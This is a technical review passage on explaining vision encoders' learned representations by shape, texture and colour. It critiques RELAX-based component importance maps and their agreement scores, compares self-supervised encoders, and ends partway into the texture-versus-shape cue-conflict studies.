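# Explaining learned representations by perceptual components such as shape, texture and colour

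## What a perceptual component is and what it would explain

Many computer-vision systems begin with an encoder, which is all or part of a neural network and turns an image into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. This list, or vector, is the image's representation. Other programs use the vector instead of the pixels to sort photographs, find similar ones or locate objects. Perceptual components are properties that people can see and name, chiefly shape, texture and colour. One way to explain a representation is to state how much of it depends on each component.

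Explaining an encoder is harder than explaining a classifier because a classifier's output has a name. If the output is "lizard", anyone who knows what a lizard is can interpret a heat map of the pixels that raised the lizard score. An encoder's output is a point in an unlabelled space. In *Explaining Representation Learning with Perceptual Components*, Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024) covered random parts of a lizard photograph and recorded how far the representation moved. The resulting heat map highlighted the head and parts of the back but did not show why those areas mattered. The head could matter for its outline, its scales or its colour, and an encoder that depended on colour would presumably fail on different images from one that depended on outline. They therefore proposed a separate map for each component, such as shape, texture or colour.

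Benchmark scores don't show which features an encoder relies on either. Researchers usually evaluate an encoder by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its vectors. Yarici and colleagues point out that two encoders can get similar scores this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while relying on different features.

### Encoders and how researchers train them

The usual measure of closeness between two representations is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

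cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products of matching entries sum to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the similarity unchanged because it depends only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. The same calculation applies to the 2,048 numbers output by a ResNet-50, the network behind many of the older results.

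In supervised classification, people label the images and the network learns to predict the labels. Removing its last layer leaves an encoder. Self-supervised methods use no labels, and several of them depend on augmentations, which are random changes to an image such as cropping, flipping, blurring or shifting the colours. Two augmented copies of one photograph are called "views", and training makes their vectors more similar. A network could achieve this trivially by giving every image the same vector, a failure known as collapse, so each method needs a way to prevent it.

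SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, prevents collapse by contrast. A batch of N images gives 2N views. For each view, the network must pick out its partner from the other 2N − 1, and the loss for a matching pair i, j is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The vectors z come from a small extra network, the projection head, which researchers throw away after training. The representation is the vector just before it.

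Barlow Twins has no contrasting pairs. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, correlate each output number for one set of views with each output number for the other set, which gives a square matrix C. The loss is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum pushes each number to agree across views, and the second pushes different numbers to carry different information. In a shorter training run, the full loss gave 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 57.3% for the first sum alone and 0.1% for the second alone.

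*VICReg* (2021) uses a loss with three terms. The first shrinks the squared distance between the two views' vectors. The second penalises any output number whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, which directly rules out collapse. The third removes correlations between different output numbers within each set of views separately, whereas Barlow Twins does this across the two sets.

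CLIP (2021), from OpenAI, learns from images paired with text from the internet. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The captions provide loose supervision and often mention colours and materials. DINOv2 (2023), from Meta, uses only images. A "student" network learns to match the outputs of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The student receives different crops from the teacher, and images with patches hidden.

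The choice of augmentations and their strength affects how far training discourages a network from relying on a perceptual component such as colour. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops from one photograph mostly share a colour distribution, so a network could match views by their colour histograms and learn little else. Distorting the colours blocks that shortcut. When they raised the distortion strength from one-eighth to full, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

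### Shape, texture and colour

Shape is the geometry of an object. It includes the global outline, or silhouette, and the contours and positions of local parts, such as a handle or an ear. An image can keep one without the other. For example, cutting a photograph of a cat into tiles and shuffling them preserves the ears but destroys the silhouette. Texture is the pattern of light and dark across a surface. Yarici and colleagues treat it as a function of the ordered spatial variation in grey values. Colour is the hue and saturation of a surface, regardless of its lightness or position in the image.

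These definitions do not cleanly separate shape, texture and colour, as a photograph of a strawberry shows. The fruit's outline is a blunt cone, but an edge detector meant to extract that shape will also trace the seeds, which form a texture but have small contours of their own. Shading makes the fruit look round, which is information about shape, but shading is a variation in grey values, so it counts as texture by definition. The boundary between the red flesh and the green leaves is partly a colour boundary, so if the red and green are equally light, converting the photograph to grey removes part of the outline along with the colour.

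Researchers therefore have to choose an image operation to stand for each component. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, represent shape by an estimated depth map inside the object's silhouette. For texture, they turn the object grey, cut out square patches that lie almost entirely within it, and join four of them at random. For colour, they scramble the phases of the image's spatial frequencies, which destroys the layout. This keeps the strength of each frequency, so some trace of how coarse or fine the pattern is probably remains. Yarici and colleagues instead use an edge drawing for shape and, for colour, whatever is lost when the image is converted to grey. An edge drawing includes surface details such as seeds, which a depth map leaves out, so "shape" can refer to different things in different studies.

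Ge and colleagues also show how much the components can overlap in practice. They picked twelve kinds of object, including vehicles, that they expected people to tell apart mainly by shape, and trained one network on each kind of reduced image. The shape network reached 90%, the texture network 84% and the colour network 71%, although the texture network never received a silhouette. Its patches may have contained some shape information. Vehicles may also have characteristic surfaces, in which case texture and shape predict each other in the world even though they are separate in the image. Which component matters also depends on the comparison, since stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse but shape is needed to distinguish it from a car painted with zebra stripes.

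The choice of these three components is based largely on vision science. In *Separate Channels for Processing Form, Texture, and Color*, Cavina-Pratesi, Kentridge and colleagues (2010) tested two patients whose brain damage had left them unable to recognise many objects by sight. The patients judged whether pairs of computer-made furry balls were the same or different, when the balls could differ in only shape, texture or colour. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Patient DF scored 54% on shape, 74% on texture and 85% on colour. Patient MS showed the reverse pattern, scoring 81% on shape, 52% on texture and 54% on colour. Healthy people of similar age scored between 87% and 91% on all three. Brain scans of healthy volunteers then located separate areas that responded to changes in each property, along with other areas that responded to all three.

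The separation is less clean than that study's title suggests. In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, Taylor and Xu (2022) could predict both the colour and the form of a pattern from activity in the early visual areas, in the areas that respond most to shape, and in one of the two colour areas they examined. These results are compatible with the patients' scores, since a region can carry information about colour even if a person's colour judgements don't depend on that region. The visual system also uses colour to work out shape, since some patients who no longer experience hue can still detect an edge defined only by a difference in hue (*Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*).

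People also see properties other than shape, texture and colour. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour or texture* reports that MS could still judge how glossy a surface was, which suggests that gloss depends on yet another area. Depth and motion are further candidates. Shape, texture and colour are a reasonable first set of components for describing still images, but an encoder need not organise its vectors by them.

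### Components chosen in advance and components found in the model

When researchers choose the components beforehand, they can explain a representation only in terms of those components. If an encoder mostly responds to gloss, or to whether a scene is indoors, researchers using three image filters will still attribute its representation to shape, texture and colour. The advantage is that the components are defined before the experiment starts, and researchers can compare different encoders on the same scale.

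The alternative is to derive components from the model and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person then looks at the images that activate a direction most strongly and names it "stripes" or "red". Another approach learns a small set of non-negative scores for each image, which together reproduce the similarities between images. These scores are called similarity dimensions. Either approach can find components that nobody thought to look for, but the names are a person's guesses, and the components may not be the only ones possible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sparse autoencoders don't yield a unique decomposition. Several trained on the same model may learn different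 individual directions, even where the larger subspace they cover stays the same.

### Decodable, sensitive and used

However a study arrives at its components, "the encoder represents texture" can mean three things, and papers slide between them.

Calling texture a component of a representation can mean that texture is decodable, that is, that someone could predict an image's texture from its vector. In the notation of *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a property M is decodable from a vector φ if some permitted readout R brings the expected error E[ℓ(R(φ), M)] below a chosen tolerance. Whether a property is decodable therefore depends on which readouts are permitted. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity, though no simple linear readout can extract it. A property can also remain decodable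 after training that pushes the network to ignore it. Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR in this way by adding rotation to its augmentations. A small classifier then predicted the rotation with only 25.6% accuracy from the projection head's output, where guessing would give 25%, but with 67.6% accuracy from the representation one step earlier.

It can also mean that the representation is sensitive to texture, so altering the texture moves the vector. If x is the image, x′ the altered image and f the encoder, 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)) measures the movement.

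It can also mean that the model uses texture, so that removing the texture changes the model's later behaviour. Formally, the distribution of outputs differs between do(M = m₁) and do(M = m₂), where "do" means that an experimenter sets the property instead of waiting for it to vary. An encoder by itself does nothing with its vectors, so a claim of use must refer to a later layer, a classifier or some other task. Baker and colleagues make a related point with the example of a rat in a maze. Details of the wall's texture don't help the rat find food, but they may become useful once it wants to climb out.

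In an invented example, an encoder gives each photograph of a cup three numbers. The first is 3 for a speckled glaze and −3 for a plain one, the second is 1 if the cup has a handle and −1 if not, and the third is 0.1 for red and −0.1 for blue. A program uses only the second number to sort the cups into "mugs" and "beakers". The example starts with a speckled red cup with a handle, (3, 1, 0.1), and changes one property at a time.

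| Change | Decodable? | Cosine similarity to the original | Does the sorting change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture: speckled to plain | Yes | −0.80 | No |
| Shape: handle removed | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| Colour: red to blue | Yes | 0.998 | No |

All three properties can be decoded perfectly from the vector. Texture changes the vector by far the most but has no effect on the sorting, which depends entirely on shape, even though shape changes the vector much less. Colour barely changes the vector, but a different program that looked for red cups could rely on it entirely.

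Sensitivity doesn't guarantee easy decoding either. Suppose the first number were 3 for speckled cups with handles and plain cups without them, and −3 for the rest. Changing the glaze would move the vector just as far as before, but no linear readout could get the glaze right for every cup, because that would require multiplying the first number by the second.

Different experiments test each claim. To test decodability, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, on frozen vectors. To test sensitivity, they mask or weaken a component in the image and measure how the vector changes, as in studies that use importance maps. To test use, they must look for a change in behaviour. They can edit the image and record a classifier's answer, as in the long dispute over whether image classifiers favour texture over shape, or they can remove something inside the model and measure how well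 it still does its task.

*Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams in a patient with visual agnosia* describes a man, AC, who used colour to name everyday objects. He named all of them, though slowly, when they had their natural colours, but only 15% when the experimenters masked the colour. Healthy participants could see the colours too but didn't need them for the task, since they named all the objects either way.

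If a classifier's accuracy holds steady after someone deletes its "texture" directions, the classifier may never have used texture, or it may have recovered the same information from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later parts of the network partly compensated for the removed parts, by an amount that varied from input to input.

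## Importance maps for colour, shape and texture in a single image

Covering random parts of the lizard photograph gave an importance map, an image-sized grid of scores showing how much each pixel matters to the representation. Yarici and colleagues made separate maps for colour, shape and texture by changing what the covering, or mask, removes. They took the rest of the procedure from an earlier method, RELAX, whose formula causes some of the difficulties in interpreting their results.

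### How RELAX scores a pixel

*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) adapts RISE, which masks random parts of an image and records a classifier's score for one class. An encoder has no class scores, so RELAX records the cosine similarity between the vectors for the whole image and the masked image.

Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid. A random draw sets each cell to 1, which keeps that part of the image, or to 0, which hides it. The program enlarges the grid smoothly until it is slightly bigger than the image, then crops it at a random position. This gives a mask M of large, soft-edged patches with values between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by M, pixel by pixel, blanks out the hidden patches.

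If h is the vector for the whole image and hₙ is the vector for the image under mask n, the importance of the pixel in row i and column j is

Rᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ s(h, hₙ) Mᵢⱼ(n)

where s is cosine similarity and N is the number of masks. The factor Mᵢⱼ(n) means that a pixel gets credit for the similarity only when the mask leaves it visible. If a mask hides the lizard's head and the vector moves a long way, the pixels that stayed visible get little credit from that mask. Masks that keep the head give high similarities, and the head's pixels share in all of them. Over many masks the head therefore ends up with a higher average than the background.

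It's easier to see what the scores mean if every mask value is exactly 0 or 1 and each pixel stays visible with probability p. The formula then approaches

Rᵢⱼ = p × (average similarity over the masks that keep the pixel)

A pixel that makes no difference doesn't get a score of 0. Its score is p times the average similarity over all masks. Subtracting that baseline leaves

p(1 − p) × (average similarity when the pixel is visible − average similarity when it is hidden)

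which is what most people would mean by the pixel's importance. RELAX does not subtract the baseline. This is harmless for a heat map, because the colours show only which pixels score higher than others, but it matters as soon as anyone adds up the scores or compares them between encoders. In an extreme case, if no mask moves the vector at all and p is 0.5, every pixel scores 0.5. The version of the algorithm that Wickstrøm and colleagues ran in their experiments divides by the sum of the mask values instead of by N, so there the same flat map has the value 1 everywhere.

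The number of masks sets the precision. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error stays below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²)

They used 3,000 masks and state that the resulting error is below 0.01 with probability 0.99. Their formula gives a bound of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and a bound of 0.01 would take about 26,500. The mistake probably has little practical effect, since the errors they measured were far below the bound. For the 8,000 masks that Yarici and colleagues used, the bound is about 0.018.

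RELAX can show differences between encoders that benchmark scores don't show. In one photograph with a bird in front and a less obvious bird behind, a supervised encoder and SwAV, a self-supervised encoder trained by grouping images into clusters, both depended on the second bird, while SimCLR hardly did. The method also works on any function that turns an image into a vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to a hand-designed descriptor that records the directions of edges, and for a photograph of a cat on a staircase, much of the map's emphasis was on a cord running along the stairs.

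The first of three tests of the maps checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on an object. For SimCLR on a standard set of photographs, it did 68.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best of three gradient-based methods. This is good evidence that the maps are accurate only if the encoder depends on the object, because an accurate map of an encoder that relied on the background would fail the test.

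The second test measured whether high-scoring pixels mattered to a classifier's predictions, and RELAX again did better than the gradient methods. However, the classifier was AlexNet, not one of the encoders the maps were meant to explain, so the pixels may not have mattered to those encoders. The third test was a user study in which 13 people looked at ten images and chose which of six maps best matched how they would explain the important content of each image themselves. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, and a variant that drops uncertain pixels got 29. These votes show that people found the maps plausible, but not that the maps were faithful to the encoder.

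### Related methods without labels

There are other ways to explain a vector without labels. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) scores both input features and training examples, so an explanation can include the images that shaped a representation. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces COCOA, a method in which the user chooses two sets of images, the corpus and the foil. COCOA finds the features that make an image's vector similar to the corpus and different from the foil.

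COCOA addresses a narrower question than RELAX, but often a more useful one. It can explain why an encoder places a lizard near other lizards and away from snakes, in which case the legs might matter more than the head. RELAX compares the image only with damaged copies of itself.

Neither method separates a pixel's colour from its role in an outline or texture. RELAX can't either, because blanking a patch removes its colour, outline and texture together.

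### Changing what the mask removes

Yarici and colleagues kept RELAX's averaging formula but replaced the blank patches with patches that lack one component. They made four maps for each image, including an ordinary one they call the overall map.

For the colour map, they convert a copy of the photograph to greyscale and mix it with the original. Where the mask is 1, the image keeps its colour, and where the mask is 0, it turns grey:

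X_MC = X ⊙ M + X_grey ⊙ (1 − M)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The similarity is between the original photograph and this partly grey one. If greying the lizard's back changes the vector and greying the rock behind it does not, the back scores higher on the colour map.

The shape map starts from a drawing. The Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm from the 1980s, turns the photograph into an image of lines that mark sharp changes in brightness. The mask then blanks out parts of this drawing:

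X_MS = X_edge ⊙ M

The encoder receives the full drawing and the masked drawing, and the similarity is between those two.

For texture, they begin with the greyscale photograph and blur the masked patches. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which smooths out scales, feathers or fur. It would also soften the object's outline, so they protect the edges by treating every pixel on a Canny line as visible:

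X_MT = X_grey ⊙ M_t + X_blur ⊙ (1 − M_t)

The modified mask M_t is 1 wherever the original mask M is 1 or there is an edge, so the procedure never blurs edges. It measures the similarity between the grey photograph and the partly blurred one. How well the mask protects shape depends on the edge detector, and it can protect texture too. If the detector draws a line round each seed of a strawberry, those lines stay sharp. The averaging step uses M instead of M_t, so a pixel on an edge gets a texture score even though it is never blurred. That score must come from the neighbouring pixels that the same patch covers.

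| Map | Starting image | What happens in the masked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Photograph | Everything goes blank |
| Colour | Photograph | Colour turns to grey |
| Shape | Edge drawing | Lines disappear |
| Texture | Grey photograph | Detail blurs, except on edges |

In the lizard photograph, the head scored highly on the overall and shape maps but not on the colour and texture maps. Yarici and colleagues conclude that the head mattered mostly because of its shape. That is a reasonable guess, but the maps show only that the overall and shape scores are high in the same place. They would look the same if the head contained many lines but mattered because of some property that none of the component maps measures, such as the contrast between a bright eye and dark skin.

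### The experiment and its scores

The main experiment compared four ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, one with supervision and the others with SimCLR, VICReg and Barlow Twins. Yarici and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from each of five collections: ImageNet, cars, birds, flowers and CURE-OR. From CURE-OR, they took pictures of a single object on an empty background. With 8,000 masks for each of four maps, one image needs about 32,000 runs of the encoder. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) write that methods of this general kind tend to be either slow or inaccurate, and they train a second network to produce the maps instead.

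A thousand heat maps are hard to compare by eye, so Yarici and colleagues reduced each component map to one number, the agreement score. It multiplies the component map by the overall map, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products:

Z = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ(component) × Rᵢⱼ(overall)

A high score is taken as a sign that the component is important to the representation.

| Encoder | Colour | Shape | Texture |
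|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.261 |
| SimCLR | 0.309 | 0.557 | 0.239 |
| VICReg | 0.489 | 0.770 | 0.477 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.470 | 0.803 | 0.490 |

They suggest that SimCLR relies more on shape because it trains on views with shifted colours and added blur, which should make its vectors less sensitive to colour and texture. They attribute the higher scores of VICReg and Barlow Twins on everything to loss functions that counteract collapse.

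The first explanation fits SimCLR but is harder to reconcile with the other two self-supervised encoders, VICReg and Barlow Twins. They also train on views with distorted colours and blur. If those augmentations lowered the scores, both encoders should score below the supervised encoder on colour and texture, but they score above it. They also score higher on shape, so there is no sign of a trade-off between components.

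The augmentation account fits the scores better if they are compared as proportions of each encoder's total. Colour makes up 40% of the total for the supervised encoder and between 27% and 28% for each of the three self-supervised encoders. The share for shape rises from 34% to between 44% and 50%. The share for texture shows no such pattern, at 25% for the supervised encoder, 22% for SimCLR, and 27% or 28% for the others. Comparing proportions assumes that whatever raises the scores of VICReg and Barlow Twins multiplies all three components by the same factor. The method does not guarantee this, so the result for colour is suggestive at best.

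Protection against collapse is a weak explanation for the higher scores. SimCLR's loss also guards against collapse, so we would still need to explain why one form of protection raises the agreement scores and another doesn't. Yarici and colleagues also used ready-made encoders, one of each kind, which can differ in training length and augmentation settings as well as in the loss. Four encoders are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

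They then kept SimCLR and changed the images.

| Images | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.309 | 0.557 | 0.239 |
| Birds | 0.300 | 0.588 | 0.319 |
| Cars | 0.330 | 0.589 | 0.165 |
| Flowers | 0.355 | 0.550 | 0.252 |
| CURE-OR | 0.420 | 0.742 | 0.488 |

Texture scores are higher for birds than for cars, as expected given that feathers are more textured than smooth metal. Flowers have the highest colour score of the four ordinary collections, but their lead over cars is only 0.025 and the paper gives no margin of error. Yarici and colleagues also say that colour is crucial for distinguishing flowers from other objects, but the experiment did not test whether colour is used this way, because it had no classifier.

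The pictures of single objects score highest on all three components. Yarici and colleagues attribute this to the objects' small size. When everything of interest is in one place, every map highlights that place, so the maps overlap. This explanation seems right, but it makes the other scores harder to interpret. If overlap in location can raise the texture score from 0.239 to 0.488 with the same encoder, a similar difference between two encoders might also be due to location.

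### Evidence that points the other way

A more direct comparison had mixed results for colour. In *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning*, Zhuang (2023) trained four encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One was supervised, and the others used SimCLR and two related self-supervised methods, MoCo and SimSiam. All four used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

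Zhuang first collected 265 test images that all three self-supervised encoders misclassified in the same way and the supervised one classified correctly. Many of the errors seemed to be based on colour, such as classifying a brown plane as a horse. For each of the 265 images, Zhuang found the four closest images in the representation space and measured how much their hues differed from that of the original image. The average difference was between 27.0 and 28.9 for the self-supervised encoders and 33.2 for the supervised one, so the self-supervised encoders had placed images of similar colour closer together.

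This result is weaker than it looks because Zhuang picked images on which the self-supervised encoders failed. If colour causes some of their errors, a sample containing only their errors will exaggerate its influence. The supervised encoder classified all of these images correctly, so its neighbours are more likely to share a class and vary in colour. A random sample might show a smaller gap or none.

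Converting the whole test set to greyscale suggested the opposite. The supervised encoder lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy, and the self-supervised ones lost between 3.4 and 4.4. Both findings can be true because an encoder can place images of similar colour near each other while a classifier gets most of its information from the rest of the vector. The greyscale test measures how much the classifier uses colour, whereas the neighbour test is closer to measuring how sensitive the representation is to colour.

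Zhuang contradicts Yarici and colleagues more plainly on shape, though the evidence is modest. On 261 hand-picked silhouettes, the supervised encoder was right 60.9% of the time, SimSiam 56.7%, MoCo 55.2% and SimCLR 46.7%. SimCLR did worst here, yet Yarici and colleagues take its high shape score in their own study as the clearest sign that shape has replaced colour. However, the supervised encoder was also about 7 points better on ordinary photographs, so the gaps for SimSiam and MoCo may only reflect general accuracy. SimSiam's gap amounts to 11 silhouettes. Only SimCLR's deficit of 14 points is clearly larger than the gap on photographs. The two studies also use different images, networks and training, so neither refutes the other.

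### What a high agreement score means

An invented example with two pixels illustrates a more basic doubt about the agreement score. Each pixel either keeps its colour or turns grey, which gives four equally likely masks. One encoder is unaffected by colour. Another depends only on the colour of pixel 1, and its similarity falls to 0.6 when that pixel turns grey.

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Similarity: encoder blind to colour | Similarity: encoder dependent on pixel 1's colour |
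|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | Grey | 1 | 1 |
| Grey | Colour | 1 | 0.6 |
| Grey | Grey | 1 | 0.6 |

For each pixel, the formula adds the similarities from the two rows in which that pixel keeps its colour and divides by four. The colour-blind encoder gets (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 for both pixels, so its colour map is (0.5, 0.5). For the other encoder, pixel 1 gets (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and pixel 2 gets (1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.4, so the map is (0.5, 0.4).

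Both are correct as heat maps. The first is flat, and the second ranks pixel 1 above pixel 2. But the colour-blind encoder has the larger total, 1.0 compared with 0.9.

The colour-blind encoder also gets the larger agreement score. Suppose both encoders have the overall map (0.5, 0.4). The colour-blind one could have this map because it might depend on the brightness of pixel 1. Its agreement score for colour is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, while the encoder that depends on colour scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.41. If we interpreted these scores the way Yarici and colleagues interpret theirs, we would conclude that colour matters more to the encoder that can't see it.

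This happens because RELAX leaves a baseline in its maps. Subtracting p times the average similarity changes the colour-blind encoder's map to (0, 0) and the other encoder's map to (0.1, 0). Correcting the overall maps in the same way gives the colour-blind encoder a score of 0 and the other a score above 0, as they should have.

Whether this problem affects the published scores depends on how Yarici and colleagues scaled their maps before multiplying them. Their paper doesn't describe any scaling, but the formula as printed can't have produced the published scores. A 224 × 224 image, the size RELAX uses, has 50,176 pixels. If the values in both maps were around 0.4, their products would sum to about 8,000, whereas the published scores lie between 0.165 and 0.803.

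Yarici and colleagues may have divided the sum by the number of pixels. They built their public code on RELAX's, whose maps have a maximum value of 1, so the average product would also lie between 0 and 1. The two-pixel problem would then apply in full, and a high score could mean that the vector hardly changes when the component is removed, which is the opposite of what they conclude.

However, simple averaging fits the SimCLR scores poorly. No value on the shape map can exceed 1, so a shape score of 0.557 requires the overall map to average at least 0.557. Given the colour score of 0.309, the colour map's average, weighted by the overall map, could then be no more than about 0.309/0.557 = 0.55. Turning random patches grey would therefore have to cut the cosine similarity roughly in half, which would be surprising in an encoder trained partly to match colour photographs with grey copies.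 It seems more likely that each map was rescaled first, for example by setting its lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1.

Rescaling removes the two-pixel problem but creates another. A third encoder's similarity might fall only to 0.99 when pixel 1 loses its colour. Its colour map, (0.5, 0.4975), rescales to (1, 0), as does the map of the encoder whose similarity fell to 0.6. Both encoders get the same agreement score, although removing the colour moves the second one's vector forty times as far by the usual measure of 1 minus the similarity. A correlation coefficient has the same weakness, because it discards the size of the differences. With any of these methods, the score shows whether a component matters in the same places as the image as a whole, but not how much it matters.

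Rescaling the maps could also explain why VICReg and Barlow Twins score so high. In a bird photograph that Yarici and colleagues use to compare the encoders, the supervised encoder highlights only the head on both the overall and shape maps, while VICReg and Barlow Twins highlight the shape of the whole body. The sum of the products is larger when more of the image has values near 1 on both maps. If VICReg and Barlow Twins also highlight more of the image in the other 999 photographs, their higher scores may mean only that they respond to larger areas. Publishing the size of the highlighted area alongside each score would settle whether area explains the difference.

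### Three starting images and unfamiliar inputs

Comparing components within one encoder raises a separate problem, because each map starts from a different image. The colour map measures how far the vector moves from the photograph's vector, the texture map measures how far it moves from a grey photograph's, and the shape map measures how far it moves from a line drawing's. The method never measures the effect of removing shape from the photograph.

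A shape map made from a line drawing can highlight an object's outline even when outlines have no influence on how the encoder represents photographs. An encoder that sorts photographs entirely by colour, for example, has no colour to respond to in a line drawing, so only the lines can change its vector, and blanking them could change it a great deal. The map can also miss shape information that the encoder uses. An encoder might rely on shading to represent a rounded shape, and a line drawing leaves out most of the shading.

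The alterations also differ in strength. Blanking a patch of a line drawing removes everything in it, whereas turning a patch of a photograph grey leaves the outline and texture in place. Even if an encoder relied equally on shape and colour, blanking would probably change its output more. This could help to explain why every self-supervised encoder scores highest on shape, but it can't fully explain the scores, because the supervised encoder scores higher on colour. For similar reasons, the low texture scores don't show that texture matters little. A weak blur may leave much of the texture intact, and a strong one also damages fine details of shape.

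All of these images differ from the photographs the encoders trained on. Birds with one grey wing are rare, and so are photographs with smooth-edged blurry patches. Part of the vector's movement may come from this unusual patchwork rather than the loss of colour or texture. Line drawings differ even more from the training photographs.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested a version of this problem by filling hidden patches with random noise matched to the images' typical brightness and contrast. The share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on an object changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This suggests that using noisy rather than blank patches has little effect on where an overall map peaks. The result is weaker evidence about the component maps, which depend on finer differences between grey, blurred and intact patches. Noisy patches, like blank ones, are also hardly natural.

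Yarici and colleagues report no test of whether their maps are faithful and no user study of whether people understand them. A simple faithfulness test would turn the highest-scoring tenth of the colour map grey, then do the same to a random tenth of the same shape. If the map is right, the first change should move the vector further. The test would need new patches. A control with a randomised encoder would show whether the map depends on anything the network has learned. COCOA's developers ran such a control, and its maps did worse with randomised encoders, as expected.

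Yarici and colleagues argue that colour, shape and texture make explanations more intuitive because they are central to human vision, but they don't test this with a user study. They may well be right, but people might misread three heat maps as readily as one. For instance, someone could take a bright area on the shape map to mean that the encoder had recognised the object's outline, when the map only shows that deleting lines there changed the vector. A study could give people the maps for several images and ask them to predict how the encoder will react to a recoloured or blurred version of another image.

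RELAX estimates how uncertain each pixel's score is, and its variance-based estimates could also be used for the component maps. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) later argued that such estimates don't show whether a pixel is important with certainty, and proposed REPEAT as a replacement.

### Later encoders

The encoders in this experiment use training methods from 2020 and 2021 and an older architecture. No published study appears to apply the colour, shape and texture maps to an encoder released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which applies random masks to a CLIP encoder from 2021 to explain why two items, such as a photograph and a caption, are close together or far apart. The method masks one item many times, measures the cosine distance from each masked copy to the other item, ranks the masks by that distance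 and adds up a selection of them. Like RELAX, it hides the colour, shape and texture in a patch together.

The component maps can also be applied to newer networks, since they require only an encoder that accepts an altered image and returns a vector. Distance Explainer could likewise use grey or blurred patches instead of hidden ones to show whether a photograph lies close to the caption "a red car" because of the car's colour.

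## Experiments that remove one component or set two in conflict

Researchers make the component maps by altering a photograph patch by patch and measuring how far its vector moves. In an older line of research, they alter the whole image and record how a classifier labels it, to test whether the classifier uses a component. Some experiments weaken one component and count the extra errors. Others combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and check which object the label matches. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these two designs about the same network, ResNet-50, partly because they define texture differently.

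### The cue-conflict test

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as ResNet-50, pass small filters over an image and combine their outputs layer by layer, so later layers respond to larger areas. A common view in the 2010s was that early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts such as wheels, and the last layers detect whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the rival idea that CNNs recognise objects mainly by their surface patterns.

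Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on both, but they had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because such images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that look more like photographs and contain evidence for two categories at once.

One experiment started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and bottle, and 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and those for man-made objects were often pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified every source image correctly. An algorithm called style transfer then combined an object with a texture. It adjusts an image until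 the features that a network computes from it match the object photograph in layout and the texture image in overall statistics. This produced 1,280 images, 80 per category. In one, a cat has the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images that receive the shape's label and n_t is the number that receive the texture's label. If a classifier gives the shape label to 20 images, the texture label to 60 and some other label to 20, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60) = 25%, because the formula ignores images given any other label.

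Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

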